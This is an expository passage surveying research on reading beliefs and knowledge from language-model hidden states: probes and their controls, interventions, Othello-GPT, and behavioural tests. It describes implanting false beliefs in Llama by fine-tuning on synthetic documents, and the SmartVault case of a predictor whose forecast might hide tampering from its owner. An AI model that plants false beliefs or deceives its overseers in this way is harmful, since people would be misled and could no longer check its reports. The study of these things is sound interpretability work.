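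The number of dimensions needed to track every combination of a source's hidden parts grows quickly as parts are added. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), the source had five parts. Tracking their joint probabilities would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each part separately would take 10, and the trained networks used about 10. Even when the parts were related in ways that made separate tracking less accurate, the networks tended to track them separately early in training. A network like this could assign the right probability to each part and still fail to represent how the parts are related. For example, storing a 2/3 chance of a 1 for each of three bits doesn't record the fact that exactly two are ones.

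Results in more natural text are weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while nudging its hidden states in one of eight directions. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter model on the text alone. A linear probe on this model identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, while an ideal observer who knew how the text was generated did so 76.2% of the time. The probe matched the observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49. But a comparison model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising the current direction by its effects on the text, and only a small part came from learning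 which directions tend to follow each other.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tested a ready-made model, Llama-3.2-1B, on lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After roughly 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the curve. When the curve's centre jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted centre soon followed, but the predicted spread first widened and then took about 300 tokens to settle, as if the model were temporarily unsure. Linear probes could read the centre from the hidden states with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer.

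Finding such beliefs is much harder when researchers don't know in advance what the beliefs are about. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of internal features that looked like candidates. In five of them, the mixture of features predicted the next token better than any single feature did, which was true of none of the three random groups used for comparison. Levinson calls this preliminary. Even a belief that is easy to decode may not affect the model's behavior. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model's beliefs about a user's flight preferences could be decoded from its middle layers onward, but that probes could not show whether its choices depended on those beliefs.

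### False facts implanted on purpose

A network that gives a probability of 2/3 to something false has not necessarily made a mistake. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied false beliefs more directly in *Believe It or Not* by trying to implant them. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F.

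They tried three methods of implanting a claim in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, one claim at a time. They wrote persuasive instructions into the prompt, edited the weights associated with particular facts, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Then they tested whether the model applied the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

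Editing the weights directly worked poorly. Prompted and fine-tuned models both applied most of the claims. Slocum and colleagues challenged both kinds of model by telling them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and by having a second model argue with them over four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their claims, except the most absurd ones, while the prompted models often gave theirs up. Having another fine-tuned model reason longer before answering made little difference.

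Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe classified most of these claims as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. It did so for both prompted and fine-tuned models, so the probe alone would not have shown which claims a model would maintain when challenged.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts that it already knew. They trained probes to separate true from false using 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed without the model disbelieving the claim, because the synthetic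 documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, which a probe might detect.

The two repairs handle the cake claim differently. The probabilistic repair requires the analyst to estimate how often someone trains a model on thousands of false documents about baking. If half of all training histories with documents recommending 450°F were deceptions, the model's state would make the claim only 50% likely to be true, however confidently the model acted on it. A plausibility ranking can treat honest documents as the ordinary case. In the ordinary runs that lead to this state, cakes do bake at 450°F, so the model counts as believing the claim even though it is false. This result fits the model's behaviour better.

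Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions give evidence that this is more than a convenient choice of ranking. The probe is usually right about ordinary facts but wrong about the cake temperature, and the model's answers to related questions are wrong in the same direction. If the model merely lacked the information, we would have no reason to expect its errors to agree in this way.

The gravity claim is less clear. The fine-tuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model therefore fails the coherence condition, and anyone who says it does or doesn't believe the law needs to specify which of the two tasks they mean.

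## Reading a fact off hidden states and checking that it is used

Most of the experiments described so far read facts off hidden states with supervised probes, which learn from labelled cases. High scores are easy to get and to misinterpret, because a probe may have learned the answers itself or may read something that merely accompanies the fact. Even a perfect score would not show that the network uses what the probe found.

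### Training and testing a probe

Suppose someone wants to find out whether the SmartVault's predictor carries the information that a thief has tampered with the camera. They collect cases in which they are sure of the answer, run the predictor on each one, and save the hidden state h at one chosen layer and position. A linear probe turns h into a probability:

> p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the cases with tampering and low for the others. The experimenter then tests the probe on new cases, which should include some of a kind that was absent from training. For example, if every training case of tampering involved a covered lens, the test should include a camera that shows a recording. This matters because people most want to use the probe on cases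 that nobody can label, and those may differ from the training cases.

The score is usually either accuracy or AUC. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

How well a probe works depends heavily on which token's hidden state it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether a language model's answer to a question was correct. With Mistral-7B-Instruct and trivia questions, the AUC was 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. It was 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On maths problems, the AUC was 0.74 at the end of the response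 and 0.92 at the answer itself.

But when researchers try many positions, the best probe's score is partly due to luck. A model with 32 layers computes 640 hidden states for a 20-token response, so there could be 640 probes to choose from. Orgad and colleagues therefore chose the layer using a separate set of cases and kept the test cases for the final score.

### What the score estimates

Accuracy on new cases estimates how often this probe would be right on further cases drawn in the same way. The best possible linear probe might do better, since training may not find it, and a reader with unlimited computation might do better still. Only that last reader connects directly to K-knowledge. If every case in the run set has some chance of turning up, an unlimited reader is always right exactly when the state K-knows the answer in every case. (For a probe that outputs probabilities, the reduction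 in its average error from reading h estimates the usable information.)

So a probe can score below 100% even when the network has K-knowledge of the fact, and can score 100% on a sample when it doesn't. The network that counts the ones in three bits shows how poorly a probe's score can track K-knowledge. Its state is a single number, so a linear probe on it is just a cutoff. The best cutoff for parity lies between 1 and 2, with "odd" below it and "even" above, and is right on six of the eight inputs, failing on 000 and 111. The same cutoff is best for the first bit, with 0 below it and 1 above, and is also right on six inputs, failing on 100 and 011.

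| Fact read from the count | Inputs on which it is K-known | Best single cutoff | Best reader of any kind | AUC, using the count as the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.56 |
| First bit | 2 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.81 |

The two facts look equally well known when judged by accuracy, but the first bit looks much better known than the parity when judged by AUC, even though the reverse is true.

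More cutoffs would remove the parity errors, but no probe that reads only the count can remove the errors about the first bit. If a more flexible probe scores higher, then the simple probe was limiting the score. But a more flexible probe is also better at working out answers by itself.

### Probes that memorise

A hidden state that identifies the current word also determines any label that depends only on that word, even a label chosen at random. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo's training contained no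 information about these random assignments, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which tag goes with which word.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% |

The three probes score about the same on the real task, but the large one can memorise almost anything. The control can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between accuracy on real tags and on random tags was 26.0 points at the first layer and 31.4 at the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may only reflect how easily a probe can identify words there.

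*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the ideal model for the control just memorises each word's tag. A low control score therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising words, but the probe could still have learned grammar from its training examples.

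For facts about people or places, a simpler protection is to test the probe only on names that were not in its training data. A probe that relies on memorisation can do no better than chance on these names. This doesn't rule out a probe powerful enough to compute the answer from scratch. Christiano and colleagues expect the same problem with reporters. If a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, a reporter can in effect create the structure that its evaluators hope to find.

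### Answers that the text gives away

A probe can also succeed because the wording of the prompt predicts the answer. To check for this, researchers can train a classifier on the text alone and measure how much the hidden states improve the predictions.

One experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, keeps track of a simulated login page. Three failed attempts lock the account, and logging out resets the count of failures. The model reads a record of events that never mentions which of six states the session is in. A linear probe on the model's hidden states identified the correct state 88.6% of the time. This is far above the 20% achieved by always guessing the most common state, but only 11.7 percentage points above the 76.9% achieved by a classifier given only the text.

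A fairer comparison uses only cases in which the same events in a different order would have led to a different state. No method that ignores order can exceed 60.4% on these cases. A classifier based on word counts got 53% and the probe got 80.8%, so the hidden states reflect the order of events.

The probe often confused two failures with a locked account, and it was 79% to 93% confident when it did so. In these cases the hidden states probably held no clear count, and the probe was guessing. The experimenter trained two new probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on the cases that the original probe had got wrong. They gave the same answer only 34% of the time. If the model had miscounted and its hidden states held a definite but wrong count, both probes should usually have read the same wrong count. Agreement between the new probes would have been weaker evidence for a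 false belief than their disagreement is against one, since two probes can share a bias.

### Probes that fail on new material

Some probes detect a real pattern in the hidden states that happens to match the fact only in the training material. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks as probes to tell true statements from false ones. Each probe was trained on five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested on a sixth. With Llama 2-7B, probes on the best layer averaged about 83% accuracy.

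Many of the false statements were absurd, however, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion," because Azaria and Mitchell had made them by putting randomly chosen wrong values into a template. Servedio and colleagues replaced these with false statements to which Llama gave a fairly high probability. Accuracy at the same layer was then 74% for probes trained on the old statements and 77% for probes trained on the new ones. They also trained probes on Llama's own answers to trivia questions, and these probes were right only 56% to 59% of the time, depending on the layer.

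That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. To get a balance of true and false answers, Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that Llama answered correctly in about half of ten attempts. Llama was least settled on these questions, so we can infer little from the result about facts that it reliably gets right. Another language model judged the answers, so some labels may be wrong. The probes also read the last token, where Orgad and colleagues had found a weaker signal than at the answer itself.

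Orgad and colleagues tested transfer more broadly by training probes on each of ten datasets, covering trivia, maths, common sense, film reviews and more, and trying them on the other nine. Most scored above chance, but a method that used only the model's output scores did about as well, so the result may not show that the model has one general way of marking what is true. The probes rarely beat that method, and mostly did so when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions.

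Even these results overstate the probes' performance, because Orgad and colleagues counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7 to include cases where the signal had reversed. Someone relying on a reversed probe would trust the wrong answers. The results count against uniformity, Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that one way of decoding beliefs should work across subjects. They also mean that a probe validated on trivia gives little support to a claim about what a model knows in another area.

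### Another model's hidden states

Suppose a probe uses a model's hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The prediction may depend on whether this model can recall the answer, or only on how hard the question is. We can distinguish these by testing how well a different model's hidden states on the same question predict the first model's correctness, because any capable model's hidden states can reflect difficulty.

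We can't use K-knowledge for this comparison, because it is nearly automatic for anything the prompt determines. The prompt determines whether a model that always picks its top-scoring word will answer correctly, so K-knowledge of this is nearly automatic even in another model's hidden states. How easily a probe reads this information can still differ.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) made the comparison with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions. Probes on Gemma's own states scored about 0.02 higher in AUC than the best alternative. Llama's and Qwen's own states gave no real advantage, with differences between −0.012 and +0.002. By this test, most of what such probes read is public information about the question.

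However, the models agreed about 80% of the time on which factual questions they got right, so a sign of one model's success would also predict another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, without retraining the probes. On these questions, each model's own states predicted its success better than the other model's states did on all three factual datasets, by between 0.015 and 0.034 AUC. Their headline figure of about 5% is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect AUC that this improvement closed, not a gain of five points. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth. On two sets of maths problems, the model's own states had no consistent advantage at any depth.

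This may be because whether a model recalls a fact depends on what that model stored, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem. Part of the gap may also arise because the other model's states led the probe to wrong predictions. That could happen only if those states carried a sign of the other model's own success, which is the kind of private signal in question. The effect is small, and Ashuach and colleagues note that they did not test its cause.

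### Recall without truth

Even a private signal of success is not necessarily a signal of truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago. Because of this link, the model answers correctly when asked where Obama studied and incorrectly when asked where he was born. Its internal processing is much the same in both cases, but differs when it names a birthplace for someone it has no information about.

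To separate these kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts, of which it completed 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked later tokens from drawing on the name of the person or thing and measured how much the output probabilities shifted. They classed an error as driven by an association with the name if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others.

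Existing detection methods separated the other errors from correct answers with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. For the associated errors, the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69, which at the low end is no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. They also trained the model to refuse when it was about to make an error, and it learned to do so for 82% of the other errors but only 33% of the associated ones.

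A detector's overall score therefore depends on the mix of questions. In this dataset, 84% of the errors were the kind that is easy to detect. Among the most popular subjects, associated errors made up 14% of all responses and other errors 34%, so nearly a third of the errors were the associated kind, which is hard to detect. A probe will look more like a truth detector when tested on obscure names than on famous ones.

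### Defining knowledge by use

All these controls concern what a probe can read. ARC's informal definition of knowledge is stricter, saying that a model knows X when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss, the number that training tries to reduce. ARC admits that this is not well defined. Christiano and colleagues discuss it in the "Self-contained problem statement" appendix to their 2021 report, under the heading "What does 'knowledge' mean?"

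Experiments can test parts of the definition. A probe can show that some feature of the computation tracks X. Altering the feature can show whether the output depends on it, and comparing the loss before and after the alteration can show whether that dependence helps the model.

The hard part of applying ARC's definition is a comparison that Christiano and colleagues make for the particular input. The model's output should do much better in the actual world than it would have done if X had been different. Budding's image classifier, for example, recognised horses by a watermark. Relying on the watermark lowered its training loss, so it may seem to know that a watermarked picture shows a horse. Whether its output would have changed if the animal had been a cow depends on how the cow came to be in the picture. If the photographer watermarks only horses, the watermark would have been missing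 and the output would have changed. If someone had swapped the animal in the finished picture, the watermark and the output would have stayed the same. ARC's definition doesn't specify which comparison to make. Under the interpreted-systems definition, the analyst has to choose by specifying which pictures are in the run set.

### Erasing and editing a representation

Interventions test whether a network uses what a probe has found. With a linear probe, one can replace the hidden state h by

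> h′ = h − ((w · h − c) / (w · w)) w

and then let the later layers run as usual. The new state has w · h′ = c and is otherwise as close to h as possible. Setting c to its average over many cases erases the information that this probe reads. Setting c to a value typical of the opposite answer edits it, so that the probe now reads "no tampering" where it read "tampering". Researchers can also copy in a whole hidden state from another prompt, or block the attention between two positions, as Cheang and colleagues did.

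If the network uses the information, erasing it should make the network worse at whatever depends on the fact, and editing it should change the output to match the edited fact. The second prediction is much more specific and harder to satisfy by accident. Almost any damage to a hidden state will change the output, so one should compare the effect of erasing or editing with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

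The three-bit network shows how such tests can mislead even when nothing is damaged. The network outputs "odd" or "even" depending on the count, and the probe for the first bit has its cutoff between 1 and 2. Editing the count on input 101 from 2 to 1 changes the probe's reading from 1 to 0 and the output from "even" to "odd", so the network appears to use the first bit.

Other edits show that it doesn't. On input 111, changing the count from 3 to 1 alters the probe's reading in the same way, but the output stays "odd". Changing a count of 2 to 3 leaves the probe's reading at 1 but still flips the output. The output follows the parity in every case. The first experiment changed both the parity and the probe's reading, so a researcher who had tried only that edit would have concluded that the network uses a fact that it mostly does not K-know.

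Erasing has problems too. The average count over all eight inputs is 1.5, a value the network never produces, so the output component's response to it may not be evidence of how the component normally works. Similarly, an edited hidden state in a language model may be unlike any that a real prompt produces.

Interventions can also miss information that the network uses. If the three-bit network stored its count twice and could compute its output from either copy, erasing one copy would not change the output. Similarly, a later layer in a language model can retrieve information again from earlier positions. Blocking attention in several layers at once prevents more of this retrieval, and Cheang and colleagues blocked it over windows of five layers. Removing one direction from a hidden state may also leave the same information readable by a more flexible probe, so it is worth training a new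 probe after the removal.

Cheang and colleagues disrupted the hidden states at the subject's name or at the last token, and the output changed strongly for both correct answers and associated errors. The model therefore uses information about Obama when it says "Chicago", whether or not Chicago is right. However, they measured only how far the output moved, which leaves open whether it moved towards the answer that an edited fact would call for.

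### Othello-GPT

The board game Othello allows a stricter test because its rules determine both the facts and the correct response to them. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from randomly played legal games. The training data contained only the names of squares, not the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was legal about 99.99% of the time.

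Choosing a run set is usually difficult, but here the runs are the legal games. The moves so far determine the colour of every square, so by Nikolaou and colleagues' argument, even an untrained network with random weights almost certainly K-knows the whole board. K-knowledge therefore cannot show that Othello-GPT learned anything, so the experiment has to test whether the board can be decoded from the hidden states and whether the network uses it.

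Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer got about 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer of the trained network, compared with about a quarter for an untrained network. A linear probe got about 20% wrong on the trained network, which suggested that the network stored the board in a form that only a more flexible probe could read.

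Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. These probes got about 99% of squares right. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the opponent is black. Working out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and which colour moves next is a parity operation, which is why linear probes for colour struggled. A linear probe may therefore fail simply because the network represents the facts in different terms from those the experimenter chose.

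To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues picked a square, adjusted the hidden states until the probe read the other colour there, and let the network finish its prediction. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move omitted as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board after its hidden states were adjusted, compared with 2.68 when they were left unchanged and its predictions were scored against the same edited board.

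The method worked just as well on edited boards that could not arise in any legal game, with 0.06 errors. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, so its later layers must apply something like the rules to whatever board the hidden state represents. Nanda and colleagues later got similar results by simply adding or subtracting the directions their linear probes found.

The SmartVault offers no equally clear test, because nobody has rules for determining which video should follow from an edit. Suppose someone edits the predictor's states so that a probe classifies the diamond as gone, and the predicted video does not change. The predictor may not use what was edited, or it may now be predicting a fake that looks the same.

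### How much of the board the network uses

Later work has complicated the claim that Othello-GPT has a model of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's use of the board state varies during a game. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, and the network often computes its predictions in layers before those where probes can read the full board. An intervention in the middle of a game therefore doesn't show that the network uses the board state throughout the game.

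*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found that the network computes the board using many narrow rules, each handling a particular move with particular neighbouring squares. It found no general procedure for trapping and flipping discs. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a network can compute a board piecemeal and then use it, much as a person can know a product from a multiplication table. But narrow rules may fail on unusual games, so a probe's accuracy on typical games doesn't guarantee that the network tracks the board in every game.

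Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared different move sequences that lead to the same board. A network that relies on the board should allow the same continuations after each sequence. A network trained on random games did well on this test, but one trained on championship games did badly, even though Li and colleagues' probes had read about 90% of the squares correctly from a network also trained on championship games. Decoding most of the board therefore did not show that the network treated identical boards alike.

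In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues further trained networks that had been trained on Othello to output the board. The boards the networks produced were often wrong, but frequently had the same legal next moves as the true board. This makes sense given how the networks were trained, since confusing two boards with the same legal moves doesn't make the next prediction worse. On ARC's definition, the network then knows the differences between boards that affect which moves are legal, and may not know the others. The probes were built to read the colour of each square because people describe boards that way, but the network may use a coarser description.

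## Inferring knowledge from behaviour

Under strict conditions, someone who can't read a network's hidden states can still establish K-knowledge from its behaviour alone. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives the example of a cash machine that must pay only customers with good credit. The bank's rule covers only what the machine does, but the machine is guaranteed to follow it only if, whenever it pays, it K-knows that the customer's credit is good. Otherwise it could be in the same state with a customer whose credit is bad, and it would pay that customer too.

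### The knowledge of preconditions principle

Moses calls p a necessary condition for an action if p is true at every point in the run set at which the agent takes that action. The agent's local state must also determine whether it takes the action, so that it does the same thing at any two indistinguishable points. Moses calls such actions "conscious", though they require no awareness. For these actions, the knowledge of preconditions principle holds:

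> If p is a necessary condition for agent i's action, then Kᵢp is also a necessary condition for that action.

To prove it, suppose the agent acts at some point without K-knowing p. Then p is false at some other point that the agent can't distinguish from this one. The agent's local state is the same at both points, so it also acts where p is false. This contradicts the assumption that p is a necessary condition for acting.

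The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works. Moses suggests that it applies even to a jellyfish. If a jellyfish never stings itself, then whenever the cell that fires the sting does so, it must K-know that the target is something else.

Suppose that, across the whole run set, the SmartVault's predictor forecasts an empty pedestal only when the diamond is gone. If the last hidden state determines the forecast, that state K-knows that the diamond is gone whenever the forecast shows an empty pedestal. We can establish this without inspecting the network's internals. But it doesn't help with the case the owner fears, in which the forecast shows a diamond whether or not the diamond is there.

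The condition that the local state determines the action holds for many deterministic protocols, the setting in which *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) restates the principle. It also holds for a language model that always picks its top-scoring word, but not for one that picks words at random according to their probabilities. Such a model usually gives every word at least a tiny probability, so any word could follow any prompt. Any fact about the prompt or the world that holds whenever the model produces a given word must then hold in every run.

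### One exception in a hundred

Testing can rarely show that p is true every time the agent acts, and the principle doesn't apply if there is even one exception. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) examines conditions that almost always hold. In one example, Alice and Bob want to fire at the same time, but each message between them has a 10% chance of being lost. Alice sends Bob two messages and later fires no matter what happens. Bob fires if he has received at least one of them, and beforehand he sends Alice a "Yes" or a "No" to tell her whether he will. Both of Alice's messages are lost 1% of the time, so Bob fires in 99% of the cases in which Alice does.

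| What Alice has heard when she fires | How often | Chance that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 89.1% | 100% |
| Nothing | 10% | 99% |
| "No" | 0.9% | 0% |

Alice K-knows that Bob is firing only if she has heard "Yes". In 0.9% of cases she fires although she K-knows that he isn't.

A weaker link between action and belief still holds. The chances in the last column, weighted by how often each row occurs, average 99%, which is also how often Bob fires when Alice does. Zamir and Moses proved that this equality holds in general, as long as the condition is independent of whether the agent acts, given the agent's local state. So if the condition holds in a fraction 1 − ε² of the cases in which the agent acts, then in at least 1 − ε of those cases the condition is at least 1 − ε likely given the agent's local state.

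If a model's warnings of tampering are right 99% of the time, then for at least 90% of those warnings, tampering is at least 90% likely given the model's internal state. These figures hold only for the mix of cases that the analyst assumed. They describe what can be inferred from the state, and the model need not have computed any probability itself.

### Silence and error

The principle does not work in reverse. In Moses's example, the cash machine loses its connection to the bank and refuses Alice, whose credit is good, because it doesn't K-know this. But a machine that had confirmed her credit and then run out of banknotes would also refuse her, and she couldn't tell from the refusal which had happened.

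Wrong answers are no better as evidence of ignorance. Suppose someone swaps the "even" and "odd" labels on the three-bit network's output. The network is now wrong on all eight inputs, but its count still K-knows the parity on every one. Trained language models can also answer wrongly when a probe can decode the right answer.

Silence shows ignorance if the agent is sure to act as soon as it knows. Moses describes a network of computers in which one computer must print the largest number that any of them holds, and nothing else. If its designers make it print the answer as soon as it K-knows it, then it doesn't K-know the answer until it prints. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will behave this way. The model may know an answer but stay silent because training discouraged giving it, or because nobody asked the right question.

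### Consistent answers

Most behavioural tests check whether a model's answers fit together as they would if they came from a single belief, and are not meant to give a strict guarantee. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models accepted what followed from other statements they accepted. In a typical item, a model that accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also had to accept "Blackbirds have wings" to count as coherent. Ward and colleagues found no clear trend across the OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral models of the time, although coherence increased somewhat with model size.

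A model that says yes to everything gets a perfect coherence score. Ward and colleagues also measured accuracy, which helps, but a model can still look consistent by accident in many ways when the set of yes-or-no questions is small.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a much harder test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and others offered a bet at stated odds. If the model has a degree of belief z that the patient is ill, z should predict all 16 answers.

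For yes-or-no decisions, they assumed that

> logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z),

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)), and α and β are constants fitted separately for each prompt. The restriction matters because, with an arbitrary formula, one number could encode any pattern of answers at all. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Letting each model have two hidden numbers per case instead of one gave no detectable improvement.

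The approach also handles some apparent contradictions. A model might say that an event is 60% likely but turn down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If it accepts such bets only when z is above, say, 0.8, then z alone still predicts both answers, even though the model isn't using the odds correctly. Smolin and Wilder found that some weaker models' responses could be interpreted this way.

Consistency of this kind is evidence of belief, but not of knowledge. A model that judged every patient by age alone could give 16 consistent answers and still be wrong about many patients. The test also does not show that the answers reflect all the information about the patient in the model's hidden states. Smolin and Wilder found that the inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as a model reasoned, so a belief inferred at one stage of a conversation may not hold for the model as a whole.

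### Acting as if something were true

We can infer an agent's beliefs from its decisions, without asking it questions. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of belief from earlier work by Ward and others. The definition applies to causal games, which are diagrams showing how chance events and players' decisions affect each other. Under this definition, an agent believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true and would have acted differently had it observed that p is false.

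In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats. A second player sees only this choice and decides whether to attack. The second player wants to attack only weak signallers. Weak signallers slightly prefer to retreat, but they care more about avoiding an attack, so they defend as strong ones do. The second player therefore attacks only those who retreat.

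Suppose the signaller is weak and defends. The second player holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. By the definition, it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. It doesn't K-know the signaller's type, because it sees the same thing whether the signaller is strong or weak. It also has this false belief under the probabilistic definition, at any threshold up to 0.9.

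A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose that weak signallers do retreat, but the second player never attacks anyone. The second player K-knows the signaller's type, but has no belief about it because it would act the same way in either case. A smoke alarm with tape over its sensor stays silent, as it would if it had detected clean air, and it would sound if it detected smoke. It therefore counts as believing that the air is clean, although its state carries no information about smoke in the room.

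Applying the definition to a network also requires making the network observe p. In a small game, the analyst can add the observation directly. The analyst can write p into a language model's prompt, but the model may not treat it as true. The SmartVault's predictor takes only video and action sequences as input, so the analyst cannot give it the statement that the diamond is gone. The analyst could edit its hidden states instead, but that requires access to the internals and raises all the problems of interventions.

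### Telling histories apart

Another behavioural criterion is what a model treats as possible next. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this criterion in its Othello comparison. It applies to any world with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, the Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that some continuation is legal after only one of them, provided the states are defined without redundancy.

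That continuation may be long. For example, a version of Connect 4 could have 1,000 rows and seven columns, with players dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board would make a legal move more than 99% of the time. Legal next moves are therefore very weak evidence that a model tracks the board.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan and then ran two tests. In the compression test, they took two routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, they took two routes that ended at different intersections or had different destinations, found the shortest continuations that were valid after one but not the other, and measured how many of these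 the model got right. They counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

| Routes used in training | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

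The failures had practical consequences. With no detours, the model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The model trained on random routes still succeeded 97% of the time when half the turns were random.

The distinction test closely resembles the definition of K-knowledge, applied to outputs. If the agent's local state is the set of continuations that the model would allow, two histories are indistinguishable when the model allows the same set after both. This state K-knows the taxi's situation in every run if no two histories with different situations share a set. The distinction test is stricter, because the sets must also differ in the right continuations. A low score therefore doesn't refute K-knowledge. Finding the same set for two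 different situations would, but only for the outputs, since the hidden states could still differ.

The compression test checks whether the model treats two histories alike when the relevant facts are the same, which K-knowledge doesn't require. In the three-bit network, the count distinguishes odd from even inputs perfectly but fails compression for parity, because 100 and 111 both have odd parity but give counts of one and three. The network's odd-or-even output passes both tests. A model that allowed a different set of continuations after every route would K-know the taxi's situation every time but score zero on compression.

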